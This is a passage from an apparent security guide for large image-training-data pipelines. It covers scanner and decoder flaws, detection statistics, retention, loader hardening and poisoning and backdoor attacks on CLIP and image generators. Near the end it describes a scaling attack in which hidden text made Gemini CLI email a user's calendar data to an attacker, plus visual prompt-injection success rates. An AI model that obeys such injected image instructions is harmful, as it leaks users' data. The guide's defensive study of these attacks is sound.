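A scanner has to parse hostile files in far more formats than an image pipeline accepts. In July 2026 the ClamAV project fixed seven flaws, including one that had been in its code for unpacking Windows programs since 2004, according to Help Net Security's *New ClamAV security patch closes seven scanner bugs dating back two decades* (2026). Linuxiac's *ClamAV 1.5.5 Fixes 10 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the project fixed ten more in November, including buffer overflows and memory corruption. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans ClamAV*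 (2026), a French government notice, warns that attackers could use some of the November flaws to stop the scanner remotely, obtain confidential data or bypass security rules.

The damage a flaw in a scanner can do depends partly on the scanner's privileges. gHale (2026), in *Cisco Clears ClamAV Vulnerabilities*, reports that in August Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, rated a group of flaws in the scanner as high severity on Windows but only medium on Linux and Mac, where Cisco's products run it with fewer privileges. A scanner should run in the same kind of sandbox as a decoder.

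The scanner also shouldn't move or delete files. ClamAV's July update fixed a flaw in its quarantine feature. If the quarantine folder had unsafe permissions, an attacker could redirect a file after ClamAV checked it but before ClamAV moved it. The supervisor can avoid this risk by moving the files itself and using the scanner only to report results.

If a scan crashes or times out, the supervisor should record the file as unscanned, not clean, because the scan has not established whether the file is safe. *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit* (gHale, 4 December) describes further ClamAV flaws that let an attacker bypass the limits on file size and scan time and interrupt scanning.

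### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the files it looks for are rare enough. Suppose that one file in a million is a polyglot, and that a detector catches 99% of polyglots but also flags 0.1% of ordinary files. For 5.8 billion files:

- **Polyglots in the corpus:** 5.8 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = 5,800
- **Polyglots flagged:** 5,800 × 0.99 ≈ 5,742
- **Polyglots missed:** 58
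- **Ordinary files flagged:** about 5.8 billion × 0.001 = 5.8 million

The detector flags about 5.8 million files, of which roughly one in 1,000 is a polyglot. A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| Ordinary files flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 58,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,800 | 50% |

Published tests are usually too small to show which row applies. In a test by Bridges and colleagues, the signature-based tool raised no false alarms on 982 harmless files. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or nearly 18 million false alarms in this corpus. Also, the harmless files the team describes were programs, packages and office documents, not photographs.

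Running a second detector on the flagged files helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 5,685 polyglots and 5,800 ordinary files would remain flagged. If both detectors misclassified files from the same unusual camera software, many more ordinary files would remain.

### What to discard and what to study

At one minute per file, checking 5.8 million flagged files by hand would take one person about 48 years at 2,000 hours a year. Discarding them all removes 99% of the polyglots and shrinks the corpus by 0.1%. The pipeline should therefore discard flagged files automatically. It can also discard files that fail the format check, most of which are error pages or damaged downloads.

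The operator should count what the pipeline discards. If most false alarms are photos from one make of phone, the corpus may lose pictures from places where that phone is popular. An attacker could also put a known malware pattern into harmless pictures so that scanners delete them.

The pipeline should scan images individually, before packing them into shards. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that a shard of 10,000 ordinary images contains at least one false alarm is

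1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A scanner that deleted every shard with an alarm would delete almost the whole dataset.

Crashes are worth investigating because ordinary pictures rarely cause them once the format check has removed unusual files. Suppose that one harmless image in 10 million crashes a worker, and that the corpus also contains 20 failed exploits that each cause a crash. The operator would have about 600 crashes to examine, of which one in 30 would be an attack. An analyst can first group the crashes by where in the decoder's code they occurred, since many files often trigger the same fault.

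Timeouts are weaker evidence than crashes because a busy machine can cause them. Retrying each file once on a separate test machine removes most of these false alarms. A file that times out again or exceeds its memory limit there belongs with the files that crashed.

Several alarms from one domain can be worth investigating even if a single alarm isn't. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a domain that supplied 1,000 pictures would have one false alarm on average. Ten or more would occur by chance on only about one such domain in nine million. The cause may still be innocent, such as website software that adds odd data to every picture, but an analyst can find that out by examining two or three of the files. Attackers can spread files across many domains, so grouping alarms by server address and domain registration date also helps.

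Keeping such files seems to conflict with the joint guidance from NSA and its partners that "suspicious data should not be stored." That advice appears in a passage about verifying a dataset before importing it, and an operator can follow its purpose by keeping suspicious files out of the corpus. The operator can still preserve them as evidence in a separate, encrypted store that only analysts can open, with a deletion date for each file. If one file in 100,000 goes there, the store will hold 58,000 files, or about 7.5 GB at the average size.

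### How long to hold files

A holding period gives antivirus companies time to add signatures and developers time to disclose flaws. Zhu and colleagues, as summarised by Bridges and colleagues, tracked the verdicts of more than 65 antivirus engines on over 14,000 files. Detection improved with time, but individual engines often changed their verdicts. An operator who rescans held files should therefore give more weight to agreement among several engines than to a new alarm from one.

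A case involving Samsung phones shows how long it can take to identify malicious images. Project Zero (2025), Google's team for finding security flaws, reports that between July 2024 and February 2025, six suspicious images reached VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. The images were in DNG, a raw photo format, and exploited Samsung's image decoder to install spyware called LANDFALL. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified them only in mid-2025, while looking for an iPhone exploit.

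| Event | Date | Time since the first picture | Time since the last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the flaw to Samsung | September 2024 | 2 months | Not applicable |
| Samsung releases a fix | April 2025 | 9 months | 2 months |
| Unit 42 recognises the pictures | Mid-2025 | About a year | About half a year |
| Unit 42 publishes its findings | November 2025 | 16 months | 9 months |

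iTnews' *Commercial spyware targeted Samsung Galaxy users for months* gives the date of the report to Samsung. According to SecurityWeek, Samsung's April notice did not mention that attackers were already using the flaw, so an operator reading it would have had no particular reason to search old files.

Even for the last of the six pictures, a 30-day hold would have ended before Samsung released its fix. This is only one case, and the spyware's users had good reason to send it to few people. Attackers who post thousands of copies on the open web would probably be noticed sooner. A pipeline that accepts only JPEG and PNG would have rejected these files.

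The main cost of holding originals is storage. At about 130 KB each, 5.8 billion originals take up about 750 TB, more than four times as much as the re-encoded JPEGs. Deleting each original after a fixed number of days saves little storage on a fast crawl. img2dataset has downloaded 5.8 billion images in 7 days, which is over 100 TB of originals a day, so any hold longer than a week would have to cover the whole corpus. Storing that much would cost $7,500 a month, assuming a price of $10 per terabyte per month. The originals also include private photographs and possibly illegal ones, which is a reason not to keep them indefinitely.

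An operator can keep less than everything:

- **All hashes:** at 32 bytes each, they take up 186 GB. If researchers publish the hashes of malicious files, the operator can search for them years later, though a small change to a file gives it a different hash.
- **All files that crashed a decoder or exceeded its limits:** these are the likeliest failed attacks.
- **A random 1% of the other originals:** this takes 7.5 TB. If the crawl collected 100 copies of a crafted file, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

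Re-encoded images don't have to be quarantined as long as the originals. If one process decoded the originals and a separate one wrote the new files, a few weeks is enough time to review the crashes. An operator who trains on the original files has more reason to hold them longer.

Ninety days is a reasonable minimum hold for the full set of originals. Pillow's three feature releases between April and October 2026 came 91 and 107 days apart, so a 90-day hold will often include the next set of fixes. Holding the originals that long costs $22,500 at the assumed price.

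### A flaw disclosed after the crawl

Suppose an operator collects 5.8 billion images in the first week of March, in 580,000 shards. On 20 April the developers of the JPEG decoder announce that one version had a memory overflow that only progressive JPEGs can trigger. The operator has to find out what that version processed.

The operator searches the records for every worker build that contained the faulty version, including copies inside other packages, which a search for the main program's name can miss. JFrog observed that hundreds of projects inherited the PixelSmash flaw through FFmpeg and that most could not detect it themselves. Suppose the affected builds decoded 40% of the corpus, or 2.32 billion images.

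The format check recorded each JPEG's compression method before decoding, so analysts can use its records to find the progressive JPEGs, which could have triggered the overflow. If 30% of the images were progressive JPEGs, that is 696 million files. Analysts should start with the ones that crashed a worker, but a successful exploit may not have caused a crash.

**Which outputs must the operator rebuild?** This depends on what an attacker could have changed from inside a worker:

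| Arrangement | What the attacker could change | Outputs to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| One image per worker, no write access | The crafted picture itself | None, unless the attacker could have escaped the sandbox |
| 100 images per worker, no write access | Later pictures in the same batch | All 2.32 billion images, because almost every batch had a progressive JPEG |
| One process decodes and writes each shard | Everything in that shard | 232,000 shards |
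| The same, with write access to all the output | Any shard | All 580,000 shards |

In the last arrangement, shards from unaffected builds are suspect too, because a compromised process could have replaced them.

Scanning the shards with updated antivirus software can't establish that they are clean. They contain new JPEGs rather than the original files, so the exploit probably isn't in them even if it worked. The attack may have left only a changed caption or a substituted picture, which a scan wouldn't detect because the file is valid. Scanning the originals is more useful, but a clean result could also mean that the scanner doesn't recognise this version of the exploit, or that the attacker deleted the file after taking over a worker with access to storage. Finding the exploit wouldn't show what the attacker's code did next.

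A more exact test can sometimes show that a worker was not compromised through this flaw. It requires original files that the worker could not have altered and a precise description of what triggers the overflow. If the trigger is a value in the header, a structural check can search for it in all 696 million files. If it is in the compressed data, a corrected decoder has to process each file in isolation and flag any that would trigger the overflow. If no file contains the trigger, nobody exploited the flaw through these files.

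Otherwise the operator should treat the worker as compromised, replace its machine, change every password and key it could read, and rebuild its output from the originals with corrected software. At img2dataset's 100 images a second per core, processing 2.32 billion images takes about 270 core-days, or less than three days on 100 cores.

The rebuild is quick only if the operator still has the originals. Otherwise the workers must download the images again from websites that may have removed or replaced them. The ability to rebuild is therefore a stronger reason to keep all the originals than the chance that a later scan will detect an attack.

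While the rebuild runs, the affected shards go back to *held*, and the operator checks which training jobs have already read them. The rebuilt shards get new log entries with their own hashes and signatures. The old ones stay in quarantine until the investigation ends, because they may be the only evidence of what the attacker changed.

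## Loading the approved files on the training cluster

After a person releases a batch of shards, the loader on the training cluster decodes every image again, often with a different decoder from the one used in the crawl. A crafted file that did nothing during the crawl could therefore exploit the loader. It could also do more damage there than on a download worker, because the cluster holds the model's weights and storage credentials and runs other people's jobs.

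### The second decode

The risk is greatest if the shards contain the original downloads. A file that OpenCV decoded safely may still exploit torchvision, PyTorch's image library, because each library has its own flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-65918 Detail* describes a flaw in the GIF decoder of torchvision versions up to 0.28.0. A malicious or truncated GIF makes the decoder read beyond its memory, which can crash the program or reveal neighbouring data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10.

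A photograph corpus doesn't need GIFs, but torchvision's `decode_image` function will still decode them because it chooses a decoder from the file's contents, much as Pillow does. Calling `decode_jpeg` instead keeps GIFs from reaching the faulty code.

Training jobs usually go through a corpus several times, in a different order each time. Over five passes, a crafted image may therefore reach the decoders on five different machines.

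Some loaders send compressed JPEGs to the GPU, where NVIDIA's nvJPEG library decodes them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23272* (2025) describes an nvJPEG flaw in which a crafted JPEG causes a read outside the decoder's memory. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists a flaw in versions before CUDA Toolkit 13.0, in which certain image dimensions cause a write outside the decoder's memory on the GPU. The entry describes an attack by someone with an account on the machine, which could cause crashes or leak information. GPU memory also holds the weights during training, so a stray write might change them without anyone noticing, though the entry doesn't report this.

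A GPU decoder is also harder to sandbox. It needs access to the GPU driver, a large body of kernel code, whereas an ordinary decoding worker needs only two pipes and some memory.

Re-encoding every picture as a 256-by-256 JPEG removes most of these opportunities, including the choice of dimensions that the second nvJPEG flaw requires.

### What the frameworks' security policies cover

TensorFlow's security policy lists the input formats that its developers consider safe for untrusted data, based on the security history of the libraries that read them. The image formats on the list are PNG, BMP and GIF. The policy tells users to sandbox the processing of untrusted data in any other format, including JPEG, the format of most web photographs. The developers don't treat parsing faults in those other formats as vulnerabilities, so an operator who relies on TensorFlow's security notices might never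 hear of a flaw in its JPEG handling.

A decoder on the list can still have faults. *Use after free in `DecodePng` kernel*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a since-fixed flaw in TensorFlow's PNG decoder. When an image was too large, the decoder freed the image's data and then used the width and height from the freed data in an error message.

The policy supplied with PyTorch 2.6.0 doesn't discuss image decoding. It advises users who accept untrusted inputs to give the model only the permissions it needs and to keep libraries up to date. NVIDIA's policy for Model Optimizer, a library that makes models more efficient, gives similarly general advice about validating inputs and securing the machine. These policies leave decoder precautions to the user, so an operator has to apply the ones from the crawl to the loader as well.

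### Originals, re-encoded files and raw pixels

The table compares three ways to store 5.8 billion images, assuming that the originals average 1,000 by 800 pixels and that training reads 10,000 images a second.

| Shards contain | Storage | Data read per second | Pixels to decode per image | What the sender can still control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 750 TB | 1.3 GB | 800,000 | Every byte |
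| Re-encoded JPEGs, 256 by 256 | 173 TB | 0.3 GB | 65,536 | The picture, apart from compression errors |
| Raw arrays, 256 by 256 | 1,140 TB | 2.0 GB | None | The pixel values |

On every pass, the loader must decode about 12 times as many pixels for originals as for the small JPEGs, and then shrink each picture. Raw arrays need no decoding, and the loader can fully check one by confirming its fixed header and its length of 196,608 bytes. TensorFlow also lists them as safe, under the format name RAW. NumPy's `.npy` files are a little riskier than bare pixels because they can contain Python objects that run code when loaded. NumPy refuses to load such objects by default, and operators should keep that default.

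Storing raw arrays takes more than six times as much space as storing JPEGs, but an operator can keep the JPEGs and still get most of the security benefit. Separate machines can read the JPEG shards, decode the pictures in sandboxes and send raw pixels to the GPU machines, so the machines that hold the weights never open a JPEG. The cluster's network then has to carry the 2.0 GB of pixels a second, or about 16 gigabits a second.

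### Filenames, captions and metadata

A filename can be dangerous even if the picture is harmless. When Pillow opens an EPS file, it starts Ghostscript, the PostScript interpreter, with the file's name as part of the command. Versions from 2.6.0 to 12.3.0 didn't check that name first. Pillow 13.0.0 fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-112900) along with others.

GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026) explains that checking the image's contents doesn't help, because the fault is in how the file name reaches Ghostscript. Ghostscript treats some names that begin with certain punctuation marks as options, and others as requests to read more options from a text file. According to GitLab, the attack works even with the `-dSAFER` sandbox on, because `-dSAFER` restricts the PostScript program and not the command that starts it. To run commands, an attacker also has to control the text file the name refers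 to. A dataset folder may contain many text files of strangers' words, since img2dataset can save each caption as a text file.

The Hacker News reports that Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw moderate because the attacker must control the filename, while its score in the CVE record is 9.2 out of 10. The higher score is more realistic for a crawler that takes filenames from URLs, because website operators choose their own URLs.

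If the pipeline numbers its files 000000001, 000000002 and so on, as img2dataset already does, no name can begin with one of the special characters, and the attack fails even on an old version of Pillow. A loader that passes image bytes to Pillow from memory also avoids most of the risk, because Pillow has no outside filename to pass to Ghostscript. vuln.today's *Python Pillow* describes the official fix, which converts the name to an absolute path before Ghostscript receives it. On Linux, an absolute path always begins with a slash.

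Numeric names were useful while operators waited for updates. According to GitLab, Debian 12 and 13 still had vulnerable packages ten days after Pillow released the fix. Numeric names also protect against similar flaws elsewhere. For example, Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) release notes describe a flaw in its Windows image viewer that could let someone who controlled an image's path run shell commands.

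But numbering the files doesn't stop disguised PostScript, because Pillow would still send a malicious program named `000000001.jpg` to Ghostscript. So the loader also needs the JPEG-only format list, and the training machines shouldn't have Ghostscript installed.

Captions are still untrusted on the cluster, so training scripts shouldn't use them in shell commands or folder names. Most training jobs don't need to read EXIF data.

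### Archives and pickles

A tar archive stores a path for every file inside it. If a path begins with `../` or `/`, an extraction program that doesn't check paths may write the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over a script that the next job will run. Python's tar module has prevented this by default since version 3.14, and earlier versions that support the protection need the option `filter="data"`.

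Reading the archive without extracting it avoids the problem. WebDataset, a Python library for loading shards, reads each tar file from beginning to end and passes its contents to the training program. On local drives, this is also 3 to 10 times as fast as reading individual files in random order.

WebDataset still relies on filenames, grouping files that share a name into one training sample and using their extensions to decide how to decode them. It can also load pickles unless the operator turns on its secure mode, so one malicious pickle in a shard could run code and take over the loader. Someone who publishes or alters a shard could add one, but a website owner can't add one to a shard that the pipeline builds.

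Setting the environment variable `WDS_SECURE=1` disables pickles. It also disables `pipe:` addresses, which WebDataset uses to read a shard from the output of a command. Without this setting, an attacker who can edit the list of shard addresses may be able to run commands. Operators who use `pipe:` to fetch shards from cloud storage will need another way to fetch them before turning the setting on. The loader should also reject any archive member whose name isn't a number followed by `.jpg`, `.txt` or `.json`.

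The simplest policy is to refuse pickle files, since an image corpus contains pictures, text and numbers, none of which require them. Restricted loading and scanning have both had security flaws. PyTorch's policy describes `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` as secure as far as its developers know, but OSV's *PyTorch* advisory reports a flaw, fixed in version 2.6.0, that let an attacker run code even in that mode. In December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page, three critical flaws in the scanner Picklescan let malicious files through.

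### Dataset loading scripts

Hugging Face, the largest public host of models and datasets, used to let publishers include a Python script with a dataset to handle unusual file formats. Its library ran the script by default when a user called `load_dataset`.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a tool built to look for abuse of this feature. MalHug ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Of 176,386 datasets, 6,578 had loading scripts, and MalHug identified nine of those scripts as malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another collected details of the operating system and running processes and sent them to a remote server.

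The number of real attacks is uncertain because the team classified as malicious some models and scripts that were researchers' demonstrations and did no direct harm. The team also had no labelled collection of malicious files to measure how many MalHug missed.

At the time, Hugging Face planned to require users' permission before running a script. It later removed support for loading scripts in version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library, released in July 2025. The library now expects standard data formats such as Parquet. Older versions can still run the scripts, so an operator who installs one to open an old dataset brings back the risk. It is safer to convert such a dataset once, on an isolated machine, and import only the converted files.

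### What an intruder could reach

PyTorch's standard data loader can decode images in separate worker processes, but these workers normally run under the same account as the training program. They also return their results through Python's multiprocessing system, which uses pickles. An attacker who takes over a worker can probably take over the training program too.

An attacker who compromises a loader may be able to reach other machines. TensorFlow's server and PyTorch's tools for training on several machines accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking who sent it. Both projects say these tools are only for trusted internal networks, but a compromised loader is already inside that network. A firewall around the whole job therefore doesn't stop the attacker from moving between its machines.

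| Target | What the intruder could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Copy or alter them | A separate account for decoding, with no access to checkpoints |
| Credentials | Enter cloud storage or code repositories | No credentials in the decoding process |
| Other machines and jobs | Run code through the training network | No network access for the decoding process, and a separate network for each job |
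| Training data | Replace shards that later jobs will read | Read-only access to the data |

Operators can further protect the cluster by blocking all of its outbound connections. At one gigabit a second, an attacker can copy out a 10 GB checkpoint in 80 seconds, so an alert read the next morning would be too late. Training jobs often download packages or report their progress to outside services, but operators can install the packages beforehand and send the progress reports to an internal server.

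The data mount should be read-only for every account on the cluster. If the training account can write to the shards, an attacker who compromises one short experiment could alter the data for a much larger run.

TensorFlow's policy also warns that jobs sharing a GPU may be able to get information about one another's data, which is a reason not to share GPUs between jobs with different owners.

### A trojan in the training software

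Blocking the network doesn't stop code inside the training program from changing the model. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trojan built to show this. In its scenario, a developer installs a package that appears to speed up training. The package registers as an extension of ONNX Runtime, which runs and trains models, and can then read and change the numbers used in training.

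In the main experiment, the trojan worked with a poisoned image that an accomplice had added to the training data:

1. The accomplice added a trigger to the picture, gave it a false label, and hid a faint pattern across all its pixels.
2. The trojan recognised the pattern during training and removed it, so that the model would learn the trigger instead.
3. It then put the picture into many later batches and increased its effect on the weights.

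The finished model classified ordinary pictures normally but gave the attacker's chosen label to pictures with the trigger. With one poisoned image, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. Without the trojan, poisoning 0.5% of one collection had succeeded only 0.9% of the time with a visible white square and 10.1% with a subtle distortion. The researchers designed the hidden pattern to survive cropping and colour changes, so re-encoding may not remove it.

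These were much smaller collections than LAION-5B. The trojan repeated the picture in 200 batches and multiplied its effect by five, with the aim of making it count like 20% of the data. By the paper's formula, one image among 5.8 billion would need

0.2 × 5.8 billion ÷ 5 = 232 million repeats.

That many repeats would be hard to hide in a training run. An attacker could use more poisoned images, or might need less than 20%, but the single-image result doesn't directly apply to a corpus of this size.

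In another experiment, the trojan leaked training settings such as the learning rate. It either hid them in tiny changes to a language model's weights or taught the model to answer particular questions with code words. Rahaman and colleagues recovered the settings without error for all 19 combinations of model and dataset. Neither method needed a network connection from the cluster, because the finished model contained the information.

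Five malware-analysis tools, including ClamAV, didn't flag the trojan. Signing the package wouldn't have helped either, since a signature shows who published a package and not what it does. The attack still depends on someone installing the package, so operators should install few extensions, review new ones and pin each package to a hash. Pillow's threat model describes a related risk, in which a malicious package replaces Pillow's parser for a common format, and recommends checking the list of registered formats at startup.

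The trojan arrived as a package, but an exploit that takes over a decoder inside the training program could gain similar access to the weights. This is another reason to decode images in a separate process.

### Verifying the shards before use

The cluster also needs to know that the shards it reads are the ones a person approved. A signed manifest, which is a list of the approved shards and their hashes, makes this possible:

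1. When a person releases the shards, a program lists the name, size and SHA-256 hash of each one, gives the list a version number and signs it.
2. On the training machine, a staging program with its own account checks the signature and copies the shards it needs to the local disk.
3. It computes the hash of each local copy and deletes any copy that doesn't match the manifest.
4. The loader reads the verified copies, but has no permission to change them.

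The staging program has to hash the local copy because an attacker could replace a shard on network storage after the check but before the loader reads it. If the program instead hashed a shard while the loader streamed it, the loader could decode thousands of pictures before the hash was complete. A shard of 10,000 small JPEGs is only about 300 MB, so copying it first is practical. At an assumed 1 GB a second per processor core, hashing all 173 TB takes about 48 core-hours.

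The signature should cover the whole list of shards. If the operator signed only the contents of each shard, an attacker could delete some shards or copy one over a hundred others, and every signature would still be valid. WebDataset reads any shards it receives without requiring a list, so the operator has to add this check.

An old manifest's signature also remains valid after the operator withdraws some of its shards, for example because of a newly disclosed decoder flaw. The staging program should get the current version number from the release system and reject any older manifest. Running jobs also need a way to receive withdrawal notices. If each job records the manifest version and the shards it has read, the operator can identify which models used the withdrawn data.

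## What a valid image can still do to the model

An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour can use ordinary, correctly encoded files. Even if an operator decodes every download in a sandbox, writes a new JPEG from its pixels and verifies each shard before loading it, the website's owner still chose what the picture shows. The pipeline has to preserve the picture because the model learns from it.

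### A thousand copies of one picture

Carlini and colleagues tested such an attack in 2023 on OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They chose LAION-400M pictures on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and replaced them only in their own copy of the dataset. For each target, they took four steps:

1. They chose a label, such as "apple", and found 1,000 of these pictures whose captions contained the word.
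2. They replaced all 1,000 with copies of a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged.
3. They trained the model on the altered dataset.
4. They had the model choose the best of 1,000 labels for the substituted picture.

The model assigned the attacker's label to six of the ten targets. In a second test, the team tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject harmless pictures by substituting them for ones that LAION had marked as unsafe. The paper reports a success rate of 90% in its appendix and above 90% in its main text.

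For each target, the attack needed 1,000 of the dataset's 408 million pictures, or 0.00025%. This was enough because the attack changed how the model classified one particular picture, which probably appeared nowhere else in the dataset. The model made 32 passes through the data, so it processed that picture 32,000 times, always with a caption about apples. To make the model misclassify apples in general, an attacker would have to outweigh all the genuine apple pictures.

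The team trained only one model, and six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The attack was also crude. A search for duplicates would find one picture under 1,000 different captions, and LAION's CLIP filter, if run again after the download, would probably reject the picture because it didn't match those captions. Some newer attacks avoid both the duplication and the mismatch.

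### Attacks on newer training methods

Website captions matter less to image generators than they once did. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators. It found that since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every developer that documented its training data had used captions written by a vision-language model, which produces text from a picture. Such a model would replace the "apple" caption with a description of the substituted picture.

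Wu and colleagues therefore attacked the captioning model. They changed each colour value in a picture by at most 16 out of 255, so that a statue still looked like a statue to a person but received a caption about a cat. Three open captioning models gave the attacker's caption to between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures.

The team then trained image generators on these pictures and captions. With 125 altered pictures for each of 25 subjects, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested subject 95% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With 25 altered pictures per subject, it failed 58% of the time. In the 125-picture test, altered pictures made up a quarter of the 12,500 used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A web corpus contains far more genuine cat pictures, so an attacker would probably need many more altered pictures.

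The table shows how well four defences worked. The first three rows give the share of altered pictures that still received the wrong caption. The last row gives the share that passed a caption-similarity filter like LAION's.

| Defence | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before captioning | 0% | 89% |
| Blurring before captioning | 11% | 42% |
| Adding noise before captioning | 26% | 63% |
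| Caption-similarity filter | 0% | 94% |

For the adapted attack, the team took JPEG compression and the filter into account when altering the pictures. The filter then removed 6% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than discarding pairs at random. The test didn't include shrinking as a defence, so the table doesn't show how well the attack would work in a pipeline that reduces pictures to 256 pixels before captioning them.

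A stronger defence, which cleans each picture with an image generator, cut wrong captions to 1.7% even against the adapted attack. But it degraded the pictures so much that a normal quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that rate, 5.8 billion would take over 8,000 years.

An attacker can also make a visible change that doesn't look suspicious. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, blended logos into pictures of objects such as backpacks without changing the captions. When half of the fine-tuning pictures contained the logo, the model added it to 26% of its images, even though the prompts didn't mention it. When the attacker wanted the logo only for prompts containing "4K, high quality", altering 5% of the pictures made the model add it 45.5% of the time.

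Compression and moderate shrinking are unlikely to remove a logo large enough to recognise. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged pictures one at a time, it rejected the altered ones about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. It could detect the repeated logo when the researchers gave it several pictures together.

Some attacks leave nothing for a picture check to find. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisoned CLIP through captions alone, with a success rate of up to 95.83% despite three defences designed for CLIP. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) made invisible changes to pictures used in preference training, where a model learns which of two answers is better. One aim was to make the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Altering 2% of the data gave success rates of up to 98%. Every preferred answer was still the better one, so a reviewer could check each picture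 and its answers without finding an error.

### Comparing pictures across the corpus

Poisoned examples have to change the model in the same way, so they often share a pattern that a filter can find by comparing many examples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this on backdoors in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch. Altering 0.01% of the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset was enough for the patch to activate the backdoor every time.

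To find the altered pictures, the team trained CLIP on the poisoned data and looked for embeddings unusually far from their neighbours. Removing the most unusual 10% of pictures and training again cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%. Detection was weaker when the attacker added the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target. In one type of model, the best detection score ranked such a picture as more suspicious than a clean one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though that attack worked only 19% of the time.

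The search also found an apparently accidental backdoor. Conceptual Captions 3M contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The team recovered a cake pattern from a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset. Adding the pattern to other test pictures triggered the backdoor 98.9% of the time.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that doesn't require training the model first. It uses existing models to look for signs of poisoning, such as a phrase that recurs with otherwise unrelated pictures. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Models trained on the remaining examples had attack success rates of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

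TraceGuard failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed clean examples even from datasets with no poison. On LAION-5B, a 5.4% loss would be about 313 million pictures. These could include many pictures of rare subjects, which such a filter can also flag as unusual.

### A different picture at a smaller size

A reviewer or filter that examines the full-size picture may miss what the model receives after shrinking. Suppose that a grey picture is 6 pixels wide and 6 high, with brightness values from 0 for black to 255 for white:

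```
 20  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200   20  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
```

This is a light picture with two dark specks. The simplest way to shrink it to 2 by 2 is to keep one pixel from each 3-by-3 block. If the software keeps the top-left pixel of each block, the result is:

```
 20  200
200   20
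```

Half of the new picture is dark. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can use them to form a different picture and leave the others as a decoy. Averaging each block prevents this in this example, because a block with a speck becomes (20 + 8 × 200) ÷ 9 = 180, almost as light as the rest.

An attacker can hide changes more easily in a larger original because shrinking it uses a smaller share of its pixels. When software keeps one pixel per block, shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels to 256 on each side uses one pixel in 16, and shrinking it from 4,096 uses one in 256. Basic bicubic scaling, a smoother method, combines 16 pixels for each new one, which is still a small part of a block of 256.

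Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes a 2025 demonstration on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. When the system shrank it, written instructions appeared, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask for confirmation because the default settings for a connected service approved every action. Similar attacks worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and other products.

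The mismatch between the two sizes also matters in a training pipeline, though the calendar theft has no direct equivalent there because a model in training doesn't carry out instructions in images. Trail of Bits notes that attackers could use scaling to poison older vision systems with a fixed image size, and a pipeline that shrinks every image to 256 pixels has the same constraint. A reviewer could open the full-size file and see an apple that matches its caption, while the model trains on something else.

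Trail of Bits had to work out each product's scaling method from test images, but an attacker who targets img2dataset can run the tool and look at the result. By default, img2dataset shrinks images by averaging pixels, which makes hiding a second image much harder. The loader may use another method, but shrinking from 256 pixels per side to 224 leaves little room to hide an image, because even a method that keeps single pixels uses 77% of them. An operator who stores full-size images and shrinks them during loading has more reason to check the loader's method.

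Other experiments suggest the effect depends heavily on the final image size. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 512-by-512-pixel pictures, where their test could not recover them, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. After heavy shrinking, the attack had an average success rate of 58.75% across four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

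*Chameleon* (2025) reports an 84.5% success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for attacks that adjust each image in response to the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. An attacker who plants images for a crawler to collect doesn't see the model's answers, so they can't adjust the images this way.

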